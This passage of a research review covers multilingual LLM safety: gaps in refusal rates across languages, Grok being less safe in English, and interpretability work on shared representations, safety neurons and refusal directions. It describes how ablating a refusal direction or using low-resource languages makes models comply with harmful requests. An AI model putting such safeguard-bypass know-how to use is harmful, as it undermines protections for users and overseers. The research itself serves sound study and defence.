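- γ_L is the extra hardness that language L adds to every prompt for every model.
- τ_iL is the extra hardness of one particular prompt in one particular language, for instance because of a bad translation.
- α_i is how sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are fixed at zero. For a prompt with average α (2.72) and, for simplicity, β = 0, a model of average safety (θ = 0.92) responds safely with probability σ(2.72 × 0.92), or 92%. If the same prompt is half a point harder in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(2.72 × 0.42), or 76%. That figure is the same whether the half point comes from γ, τ or a lower δ.

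The main difficulty in fitting the model is that raising γ by half a point has the same effect as raising τ by half a point for every prompt in the language. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption, the horseshoe prior, that pulls each remaining τ value towards zero unless the data strongly support a large one.

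No term in the equation measures competence. The paper calls γ the difficulty of processing a language, but γ would rise just as much if every model understood the language perfectly and every developer had left it out of safety training. The estimates show where safety is lost, but finding the cause requires other evidence. The δ values provide some evidence about the competence hypothesis, because if competence limited safety, models would tend to have negative values outside English, with the lowest in their weakest languages. The GPT and Claude models do tend to be less safe outside English, but the Grok and DeepSeek models tend to be safer.

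In the English reversal, a model is least safe in English. The study tested 16 base models at up to four sampling settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. The 22 configurations that showed the reversal came from six models: four versions of Grok, one DeepSeek model and one Claude model. DeepSeek's reversal involves few answers because its overall unsafe rate was only about 3%. Grok's reversal is large, with unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%, and for the reasoning versions they were 10.0% and 6.8%.

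The audit of Grok's responses suggests that incomprehension explains little of the difference in safety between languages. The 2.2% rate of incomprehension is an average over the three low-resource languages, with 4.0% in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. Bengali was the safest language, yet its rate was close to that of English (0.6%). Excluding these responses raised the unsafe rate in Javanese only from 15.4% to 16.1%. The audit looked for obvious signs of a language barrier, such as a request for a translation, so it would miss subtle misreadings. But when the researchers read through 300 pairs of responses, they typically found a detailed harmful answer in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language, which a lack of competence would not explain.

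The reversal also appeared on XSafety, an older set of prompts with machine translations, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. Eight of those were GPT models, which had not shown it on MultiJail, so the list of affected models depends partly on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they mention that developers may have set different targets for helpfulness and safety, which would make the reversal a product of training choices.

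Their predictions also suggest that, at least in these ten languages, whether a response is safe depends mostly on the request and the model, and little on language by itself. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict whether each hidden response was safe, scoring the predictions from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Predictions based only on the language of the request scored 0.53. Those based on how other models had done on the same prompt in the same language scored 0.90, and the full item response model scored 0.94.

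A single prompt weakens the paper's finding that the prompts with the largest extra difficulty outside English cluster in physical harms, with theft far ahead. The hot-wiring prompt, which has the faulty Bengali translation, accounts for seven of the 15 largest τ values. Without those seven, the average for theft drops from 4.0 to about 2.1, near the bottom of the list of categories.

### Where gaps remain

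*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tests refusals in four West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with roughly two million speakers. The order fits the amount of text available in each language, and the gap between English and Igala is too large to be due to chance. But there were only 14 requests per language, so a single response changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

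The design has two more serious problems. The English requests were blunt, while the others had historical, fictional or traditional settings, so the comparison changes language and framing together. And the program that counted refusals looked only for English phrases or very short responses, so a longer refusal in Hausa could count as compliance. Faruna wrote the requests directly in the target languages to avoid the noise of machine translation, which is an advantage over most of this literature, but without English requests in the same settings, the size of the language effect is unknown. The reported summary measure also doesn't match its definition. The paper defines it as the share of English refusals that disappears, which would be 0.61 for Igala, but reports 0.55, the difference between the English and Igala refusal rates.

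The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) is more reliable. Government institutes from several countries tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both from 2024, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. People who knew each language checked the responses, and their judgement overrode the automatic judge's. An acceptable response had to be relevant as well as safe, so gibberish counted as a failure, which it would not if only harmful answers were counted. On average, 85.1% of responses were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English.

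Two results from the exercise don't fit a simple ranking of languages by resources. The safeguards were somewhat weaker in Mandarin and Japanese too, although both have plenty of training text. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Swahili results differed between the two models by up to 31 points within a category of harm. The figures are rough, since each language had a single run and few annotators. For Japanese, the human and automatic judgements disagreed on 18.9% of responses, more than the gap the exercise was meant to measure. A common reason was that a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the automatic judge often accepted.

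Developers' own reports on current models give little detail by language. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model so far. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused only 0.06% of harmless ones, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. All seven languages are widely spoken and have plenty of written text, so the result doesn't show how the model performs in Yoruba or Khmer. The subject of the request mattered far more than the language. The model failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances.

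Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety as a change from Gemini 3.0 Pro, so a model could score well while keeping any gap between languages that its predecessor had. In a later card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, which suggests that a developer's new versions are not always safer.

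Outside studies are the better guide for languages that the companies' tests leave out. In AfriGuard's results from October 2026, the drop in safety from English to the African languages ranged from 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap has narrowed most in the strongest models and in languages with tens of millions of speakers.

### Why the gap narrowed

The gap may have narrowed partly because developers trained on the test prompts, deliberately or by accident. MultiJail has been public since October 2023, and most of its English prompts come from an even older dataset. Training on them would close the gap on MultiJail without closing it elsewhere. Results for Gemma-2-9B give some reason to suspect this. Its gap on MultiJail is 0.7 points, but on the harmful requests that Aziz and colleagues used, its refusal rate was about 12 points lower in Swahili than in English.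 However, Aziz and colleagues measured refusals, while the MultiJail figure measures unsafe answers, and a useless answer is not a refusal but may still be safe. The MultiJail figure also averages Swahili with Bengali and Javanese. Testing models on new requests in those three languages would be a simple check. Training on the prompts also does little to explain why some models kept a large gap, since their developers could have used the same public prompts.

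Another possibility is that companies now screen requests with separate filters, so the safety comes more from the service than from the model. Zhang and colleagues found that such filters blocked fewer than 1% of requests to Grok in each of the four languages they audited, too few to explain Grok's pattern. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 also have no gap on MultiJail. Anyone can run these models without their developers' filters, though *ROK-FORTRESS* may have tested them through services that had filters.

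Filters don't automatically work across languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one trained on nine Southeast Asian languages that stopped 48% more attacks than Llama Guard. They also cite evidence that, for most low-resource languages, translating text into English before classifying it works better than using a multilingual classifier. A company that did this could protect users in a language its chatbot barely understands, so researchers testing the service would learn little about how the model's own safety training generalizes.

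That leaves the two most important explanations, better competence and safety training in more languages. Llama 3.1-8B best supports the competence explanation. It has the largest gap on MultiJail, and its answers in African languages were among the worst written in AfriGuard. Many of the newer models are much larger and presumably read Bengali and Swahili far better. If English safety training carries over better to languages a model understands better, the newer models' gap should have shrunk even without safety training in those languages.

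But competence does not account for the differences among strong models. Mistral Large 3 has a gap of nearly nine points while Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 have none, and nothing published suggests that Mistral's model is that much worse at Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The joint exercise found weaker safeguards in Japanese and Mandarin, and Grok is less safe in English than in Bengali. These differences are easier to explain by what each company trained its models to refuse, and in which languages. Companies rarely publish the languages of their safety data, though, so this explanation can fit almost any result.

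Most plausibly, a model needs a minimum level of competence in a language before it can refuse requests for the right reasons, and by 2026 the large models had probably reached that level in languages like Bengali and Swahili. Above that level, a model's safety seems to depend more on its developer than on the language. No study has yet measured comprehension and refusal on the same requests across several generations of one developer's models, which would be needed to show how much of the improvement came from competence alone.

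## Shared representations across languages and whether they predict transfer

If English safety training changes how a model answers in Yoruba, the model must process the two languages partly in the same way. The simplest explanation is that a request produces similar activations in both languages, so training on the English version also affects the Yoruba one. This would give the competence hypothesis a mechanism, because a model that understands a language well would represent sentences in that language much like their English equivalents, and would therefore refuse harmful requests in both. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether safety training transfers best to the languages whose activations are most similar to those for English.

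### How languages come to share activations

During pretraining, a model uses the same limited set of parameters to predict text in every language, without labels showing which sentences mean the same thing. The fact that dogs bark is useful for predicting both French and English text, and storing it once takes less capacity than storing it separately for each language. Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, note that this kind of compression can align a model's representations of different languages. Shared vocabulary and partly translated training texts may also help.

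Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, examined the layers of Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into predicted words as if it came from the last layer. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the Chinese for *fleur*. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English "flower" was readable. Around the middle, "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The same pattern appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese text, which involves no translation.

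Wendler and colleagues favor the explanation that the middle layers represent concepts rather than words of any language, and that these concepts lie closer to English because most of the training text was English. The alternative explanation is that the model translates the input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model represents concepts separately from language by copying activations from one prompt into another. They gave Llama-2-7B one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered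 "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it answered "book" in Italian. The language of the answer could therefore change while the concept stayed the same.

Their second experiment is stronger evidence. Suppose the activation for "book" in a German prompt is the sum of a concept part and a language part, z(book) + z(German). Averaging over five input languages then gives:

z(book) + (1/5) × [z(German) + z(Dutch) + z(Chinese) + z(Spanish) + z(Russian)]

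Averaging the representation of a concept across languages left the concept intact. The model translated better with the averaged representation, and so did the other models tested. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have blurred the versions together and made translation worse. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain did not come only from averaging out noise. But the words were simple, and most of the languages have plenty of text.

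Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the idea to whole sentences and other kinds of input. They propose that a model maps all its inputs into one shared space, the "hub", where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. In 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations produced more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. They found similar patterns for images, sounds, code and sums, where "5+3" lay close to "five plus three".

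The hub that languages share inside a model can lean towards a language other than English, or towards none. Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, leaned towards Chinese in its middle layers even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, leaned towards no language in particular, but its representations of translations were still close together. So English can be a useful reference point for safety training even if a model's middle layers don't lean towards it.

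Wu and colleagues also showed that models use the shared space. They took the difference between the activations for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to Llama-3's activations while the model continued Spanish or Chinese text. The text became more positive, or more negative with the sign reversed, about as reliably as when they used Spanish or Chinese words. Shifting activations along the refusal direction is the same kind of operation.

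More recent work is more cautious about whether models work internally in English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied different methods to the same activations in up to 12 models, and the methods often gave different results for which language a model was using internally. The logit lens showed more English than a method that compares an activation with typical activations for each language. Models with better multilingual abilities tended to show less English. This is consistent with *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), which found that Aya-23-35B relied on English less than Gemma-2-27B. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found a shared space followed by language-specific layers in small multilingual models too.

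Bayazit and colleagues also expected instruction tuning to shift models towards English, because it often uses less multilingual data than pretraining, but they found little change. This suggests the sharing comes mostly from pretraining, and that later training has to rely on whatever sharing already exists. Their 27 languages include no very low-resource ones, where sharing matters most for safety.

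### Measuring alignment

*Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2024), a survey, gives a simple definition of alignment: words or sentences with similar meanings have more similar representations than those with different meanings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activations a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

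Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model represents three English sentences, about a dog, a train and some soup, as (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3), and their Swahili translations as (3, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 2). The cosine similarities are:

| | English: dog | English: train | English: soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili: dog | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Swahili: train | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
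| Swahili: soup | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Translations have an average similarity of 0.98, but even unrelated sentences average 0.81. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract this baseline, which leaves 0.17.

Bilingual sentence retrieval accuracy is a more practical measure of how often the English sentence closest to a Swahili one is its correct translation. Here it is two out of three, because the Swahili train sentence is closer to the English soup sentence (0.98) than to its own translation (0.94). Retrieval can fail even when a sentence and its translation are very similar, if another sentence is more similar still.

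Peng and Søgaard tested retrieval on single words. They took 4,397 concepts with names in seven languages and checked how often the nearest English concept was the right one. They also used 3,000 of the concepts to learn a rotation that turns one language's activations towards the English ones, and tested it on the rest. Llama2-13B matched 59% of the French concepts before any rotation was applied. With the rotation, retrieval was good for French and Romanian and generally much worse for Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai.

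They also argue that all the languages are almost equally alignable in principle, because a rotation fitted to every concept, including the test ones, matches them well. This is weak evidence because an activation in Llama2-13B has more entries (5,120) than there are concepts, so a rotation could match the languages closely even if they had little structure in common.

Abstract concepts such as happiness aligned better across languages than physical ones such as vehicles in all 24 combinations of four models and six languages. Llama2-13B retrieved 63.5% of abstract and 50.1% of physical concepts in French, but only 2.2% and 1.9% in Thai. Peng and Søgaard attribute the difference between abstract and physical concepts to word frequency. The median abstract word appears 12,787 times in English Wikipedia and the median physical word 5,122 times. They did not control for frequency, so this explanation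 is plausible but untested. If it is right, tests on everyday sentences may overstate how well harmful requests align across languages, since some of these requests depend on rare names of substances or devices.

The last measure compares sets of neurons, the units in a layer. Researchers find the neurons that matter for safety in each language and compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If English has ten such neurons, Swahili has six and they share four, the index is 4 / 12, or 0.33. The index also depends on the sizes of the sets, so even if all six Swahili neurons were also English ones, it would be only 0.6.

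### Toxicity training in English and its effect in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) provide the best test of whether alignment predicts transfer. They used direct preference optimization to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations per prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages. The last column gives the correlation, across languages, between retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in the toxicity of each prompt's most toxic continuation.

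| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Correlation with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.73 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.59 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.66 |
| Llama2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.78 |
| Llama3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | not reported |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | not reported |

English training alone therefore had a large effect in other languages, and a larger one where retrieval worked better. The smaller drop in toxicity in the larger models probably has little to do with their competence. Li and colleagues updated fewer than 2% of those models' parameters to save computing power, and when they trained the small BLOOM model the same way, it also stayed more toxic.

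To find the mechanism in mGPT, they used an English classifier and English prompts to identify 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic text. Many of these promote words with related meanings in several languages at once. Manually reducing the activity of all 36 cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also made them less active in every language. This is good evidence that the training worked through something the languages share.

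However, the correlations are imprecise. With 17 languages, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. Much of the correlation also comes from the difference between two groups of languages, with Romance and Germanic languages at the top and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech at the bottom.

Avoiding toxic text is also easier to transfer than refusing harmful requests. A model can become less toxic by making offensive words less likely. But a polite request for a letter that falsely accuses a colleague contains no offensive words, so the model has to work out the letter's purpose to refuse it. That may be why Li and colleagues found strong transfer while the studies of GPT-4 found weak refusals in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The choice of languages may matter as much, since the toxicity scorer that Li and colleagues used supports no low-resource languages.

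The study links transfer to how closely the model's representations align across languages, not directly to competence. Li and colleagues tested ordinary tasks in just four languages, and only to check that the training hadn't made the model worse at them.

### Safety neurons that languages share

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) defines safety neurons as those that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening the English safety neurons made models give fewer harmful answers in several other languages, but the benefit varied a lot. To explain the variation, Liang and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how much the safety neurons of each pair of languages overlapped. High-resource languages shared more safety neurons with each other, while low-resource languages shared fewer, both with high-resource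 languages and among themselves. They infer that weak overlap limits transfer, and they base their repair method on that idea. But overlap would show the same pattern across resource levels even if it didn't affect transfer.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, come closer to testing the cause. They studied Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B in English and in languages such as Korean, Thai, Bengali and Nepali, and also Chinese, which they do not count as high-resource. The more safety neurons a language shared with English, the fewer harmful requests the models answered in it. They then disabled neurons in the laboratory and repeated the AdvBench requests:

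| Neurons disabled | Languages averaged | Harmful answers, Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 15.6% | 30.2% |
| All safety neurons of the language | All | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| None | Not high-resource | 18.1% | 34.3% |
| Only those shared with English | Not high-resource | 27.6% | 40.7% |

Disabling the shared neurons raised the rate of harmful answers by 9 points in Qwen and 6 in Llama, while disabling the same number of random neurons changed it by less than 1.5 points, so the shared neurons contribute to refusals outside English. Disabling all the safety neurons raised the rate by much more, 26 points in Qwen and 37 in Llama. The two comparisons average over slightly different languages, and the shared set is smaller, but much of the refusal behaviour seems to depend on neurons that a language does not share with English. The results therefore don't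 support Zhang, Xie and colleagues' claim that the other languages have no defences of their own and rely strictly on the English ones.

Neuron counts also may not explain why refusals are weak in some languages. Both studies find safety neurons by comparing how a model processes harmful and harmless text in a given language. If the model processes the two almost the same way in Nepali, the method will find few Nepali safety neurons, or unreliable ones, and the overlap with English will be small. The low overlap would then be just another description of the weak refusals.

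### Why the correlations do not settle the cause

Languages with well-aligned activations also tend to have more training text, use the Latin alphabet and be related to English. Any of these could improve transfer by itself. In mGPT, the four languages with the weakest transfer were the four with the least pretraining text. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), which trained models to be less toxic in several languages, found that transfer correlated with script similarity and share of the pretraining data.

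Two results help to separate these factors. Czech uses the Latin alphabet and is distantly related to English, yet it was among the weakest languages in mGPT, which suggests that the amount of text matters more than the script. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied how well models apply examples in one language to a task in another, and found that transfer was much more closely related to the alignment of activations than to the similarity of the languages. So alignment is probably more than a stand-in for language family. But that study was not about safety, and neither result rules out that more training text improves alignment and transfer separately.

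The measurements can also create a false trend. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, that became less accurate the more a language differed from the others (a correlation of −0.74). In four of 17 languages it did no better than guessing. With such a probe, transfer to distant languages would look weak even if it were not. The paper also warns against counting pairs of languages as independent evidence. Seventeen languages make 136 pairs, but each language appears in 16 of them. Counting pairs here would have turned a null result into one with a p-value of 0.0006. The same caution applies to heatmaps of neuron overlap.

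A cleaner test would vary only alignment. *mOthello* (2024) came close, using small models trained on moves in the board game Othello written in several artificial languages. In some of these models, a skill learned in one language did not transfer to another even though their activations were closely aligned. It did transfer when the models also learned to produce a common set of outputs for all the languages. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, reached a similar conclusion with encoders, models that represent text but do not generate it. Measures of alignment did not reliably predict whether training for more alignment would help or hurt performance on a task, and training for alignment and training for the task often pushed the parameters in unrelated directions.

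These studies used toy models and encoders, and neither involved refusals. But they show that aligned representations do not guarantee transfer, which is a problem for the strong form of the competence hypothesis. A model could represent a Yoruba request much like its English equivalent and still fail to refuse it, because English safety training had changed later steps that Yoruba does not use. *LASA* (2026) explains the safety gap similarly, as a mismatch between language-independent understanding of meaning and safety training that favours high-resource languages. Ivanova similarly found that, in low-resource languages, the similarity between two languages' refusal directions did not reliably predict whether the direction from one would change refusals in the other.

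## Whether one refusal direction serves every language

A correlation between alignment and transfer does not show that a model refuses in different languages by the same mechanism, but an experiment can test this. A researcher computes a refusal direction from requests in one language, uses it to change the model's activations while the model answers requests in another, and counts how many refusals appear or disappear. If English safety training had built a mechanism that only English requests use, the English direction would have little effect on answers in Thai.

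### Computing the direction and testing it

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who applied it to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless requests through each model and averaged the activations of each group at the same layer and token position. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

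r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Averaging cancels much of what varies from one request to the next and keeps what the harmful requests have in common. But r also picks up anything else that distinguishes the two groups. If the harmful requests were more often about computers, r would partly measure whether a request is about computers. Researchers therefore check whether r affects refusal, by removing it from an activation x or adding it:

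- removal: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂
- addition: x′ = x + αr

Here r̂ is r divided by its length, x · r̂ is how far the activation extends along the direction, and α sets the strength of the addition.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with a harmful average of (4, 5) and a harmless average of (1, 1). The difference between them is r = (3, 4), and dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation (4, 3) has a component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 along r̂. Removing that component leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has none along r̂. Adding r at full strength to the harmless average gives (4, 5), the harmful average.

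Removing the direction tests whether a model needs it to refuse, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was removed, and refused even harmless ones when it was added. The studies below use removal, which requires access to a model's internal activations, as a laboratory test of what refusals depend on.

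Later work found that a single refusal direction is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

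*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a model that handles English and several Indic languages. It found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same across languages (a cosine of 0.90 between English and Indic languages) but almost at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal. So a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may partly reflect the detection of harm rather than the decision to refuse.

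### Transfer across 14 languages

For their multilingual test, Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a dataset with the same 572 harmful test requests in 14 languages. They made it by machine-translating English collections of harmful instructions and everyday tasks into the other 13 languages. For each refusal direction they used, they computed candidates at every layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training requests in that language, then kept the candidate whose removal reduced refusals most.

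Removing the English direction raised compliance in every language, in models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Removing any one of them brought compliance close to or above 90% in every language in which the models normally refuse. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well, but the Yoruba direction generally did not. It transferred somewhat better in Gemma-2-9B, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models.

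Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, reduced compliance to 0% in most languages and roughly halved it in Yoruba, to 28%. However, Wang and colleagues report this effect only for harmful requests, so a model that had started refusing everything would score just as well.

The researchers attribute the transfer to the directions for different languages being nearly parallel around the layer where they extracted them. Their choice of requests may explain part of this similarity. Before computing a language's direction, they dropped any harmful request for which the model was less than 50% likely to begin its reply with a typical refusal word. This is a sensible way to isolate refusal, but it excludes the requests on which safety training failed to carry over. The exclusion would matter much more in Yoruba than in German, where the models refuse nearly everything.

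The shared direction doesn't seem specific to English. Aziz and colleagues computed one from the pooled activations of ten high-resource languages. In tests on those languages, removing it reduced refusals more than removing the English direction did in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about as much in Llama-3.1-8B. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that refusal directions also transfer from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English in models that fill in a text's tokens in a flexible order rather than one after another.

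A shared direction doesn't explain why refusal rates differ so much between languages. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate was 1.9% in English, 10.0% in Thai, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The amount of text available in each language predicts the English and Yoruba rates, but not the pattern among the other three. Japanese has much more web text than Thai, and Aziz and colleagues class Japanese as high-resource and both Thai and Korean as medium-resource. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the Korean result, because the Korean requests were slightly closer to the originals than the Thai ones when translated back into English.

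Meta's choice of which languages to support may explain some of it. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, including Thai but not Japanese or Korean. But Russian and Arabic aren't officially supported either, and compliance in them was only 3.8% and 6.1%. The other two models also did worse in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, but by less than four percentage points, and for Qwen2.5-7B the differences are small enough to be chance.

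### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, so its weak transfer could have been specific to that language. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

The table shows compliance after she removed each direction. The column headings give compliance before removal, and the numbers in brackets are a corrected measure of the effect.

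| Direction from | English (4.9%) | Belarusian (24.7%) | Bashkir (87.9%) | Tajik (92.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

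The correction is necessary because of a ceiling effect. Every direction appears to work in Tajik, where compliance after removal is at least 84.6%. But the model already complied with 92.0% of the Tajik requests, so removal could raise compliance by at most eight percentage points. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (100% − compliance before)

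For the English direction in Tajik, this is (99.1 − 92.0) / (100 − 92.0), or 0.89, so removing the direction eliminated most of the few refusals. For the Tajik direction in Tajik, it is zero. A negative value means that the model complied less often after removal, which suggests that the direction did not promote refusal in that language.

How well refusal directions transfer therefore varies by direction and language. The English direction works in every language, while the Belarusian one works well in English and Belarusian, partly in Tajik and hardly at all in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from the badly aligned languages, Bashkir and Tajik, do not reliably affect refusal in any language. That is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. This is a corrected effect of 0.63, larger than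 that of the Belarusian direction in Tajik.

The corrected numbers are also much less precise where compliance had little room to rise. In Tajik, it could rise by only eight percentage points, or about 46 requests, so each point of compliance changes Δ by 0.125. In Bashkir, the 95% interval for compliance after removing the Belarusian direction runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, which includes the 87.9% measured before removal, so the effect of 0.13 could easily be zero.

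The Bashkir and Tajik directions may be weak simply because they were computed from too few requests. If Ivanova kept the rule of dropping requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, few harmful requests in these languages would have been left, and an average of a few activations is noisy. A direction computed from more requests might transfer better.

Adding the English direction avoids the ceiling, because compliance in Bashkir and Tajik had plenty of room to fall. It lowered compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So Qwen2.5-14B can refuse requests in Tajik when the direction is added, but it rarely does otherwise. The remaining compliance may be partly because too little of the direction was added, since Aziz and colleagues found that refusals in lower-resource languages needed more of the shared direction to reach their peak.

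### When the directions are not parallel

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reject a universal refusal direction for the languages they studied. They used harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, both translated literally and rewritten by native speakers to suit the local culture. They computed a refusal direction for each language in versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 and compared it with the English one. For the literal translations, 11 of the 12 cosine similarities lay between −0.15 and 0.14, so these directions were close to perpendicular to the English one. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

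They also measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

This score depends on both the length and the angle of the other language's direction. A parallel direction half as long as the English one would score 50%. Swahili in Llama scored 27%, and every other combination of language and model scored below 10%, with several below zero. Cultural rewriting made little difference to the directions, since those for the literal and rewritten requests had cosines of 0.95 or higher. But both directions are calculated by subtracting the same average for safe requests, which makes some similarity likely whatever the model does with the harmful ones.

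Oppong and colleagues did not change any activations, so they could not test whether the English direction affects refusal in these languages. Ivanova found that the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine of about −0.01, yet removing the English direction eliminated four fifths of the remaining Bashkir refusals. Harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir differ along another direction, but the model's refusals there still depend largely on the English one. Low similarity therefore does not rule out a shared refusal mechanism that harmful requests in some languages rarely activate.

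The choice of layer also matters, because a comparison at one fixed layer can miss a signal that appears earlier or later in the model. Oppong and colleagues report their cosines at layer 16 in each of these models. In Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, but its similarity to the Bashkir direction peaked around layers 35 to 40, and its similarity to the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25.

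Experiments on groups of connected neurons also point to a shared mechanism. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that disabling the connections that other languages shared with English raised the rate of harmful answers by 59 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 21 in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the same number of random connections changed the rate by less than one point.

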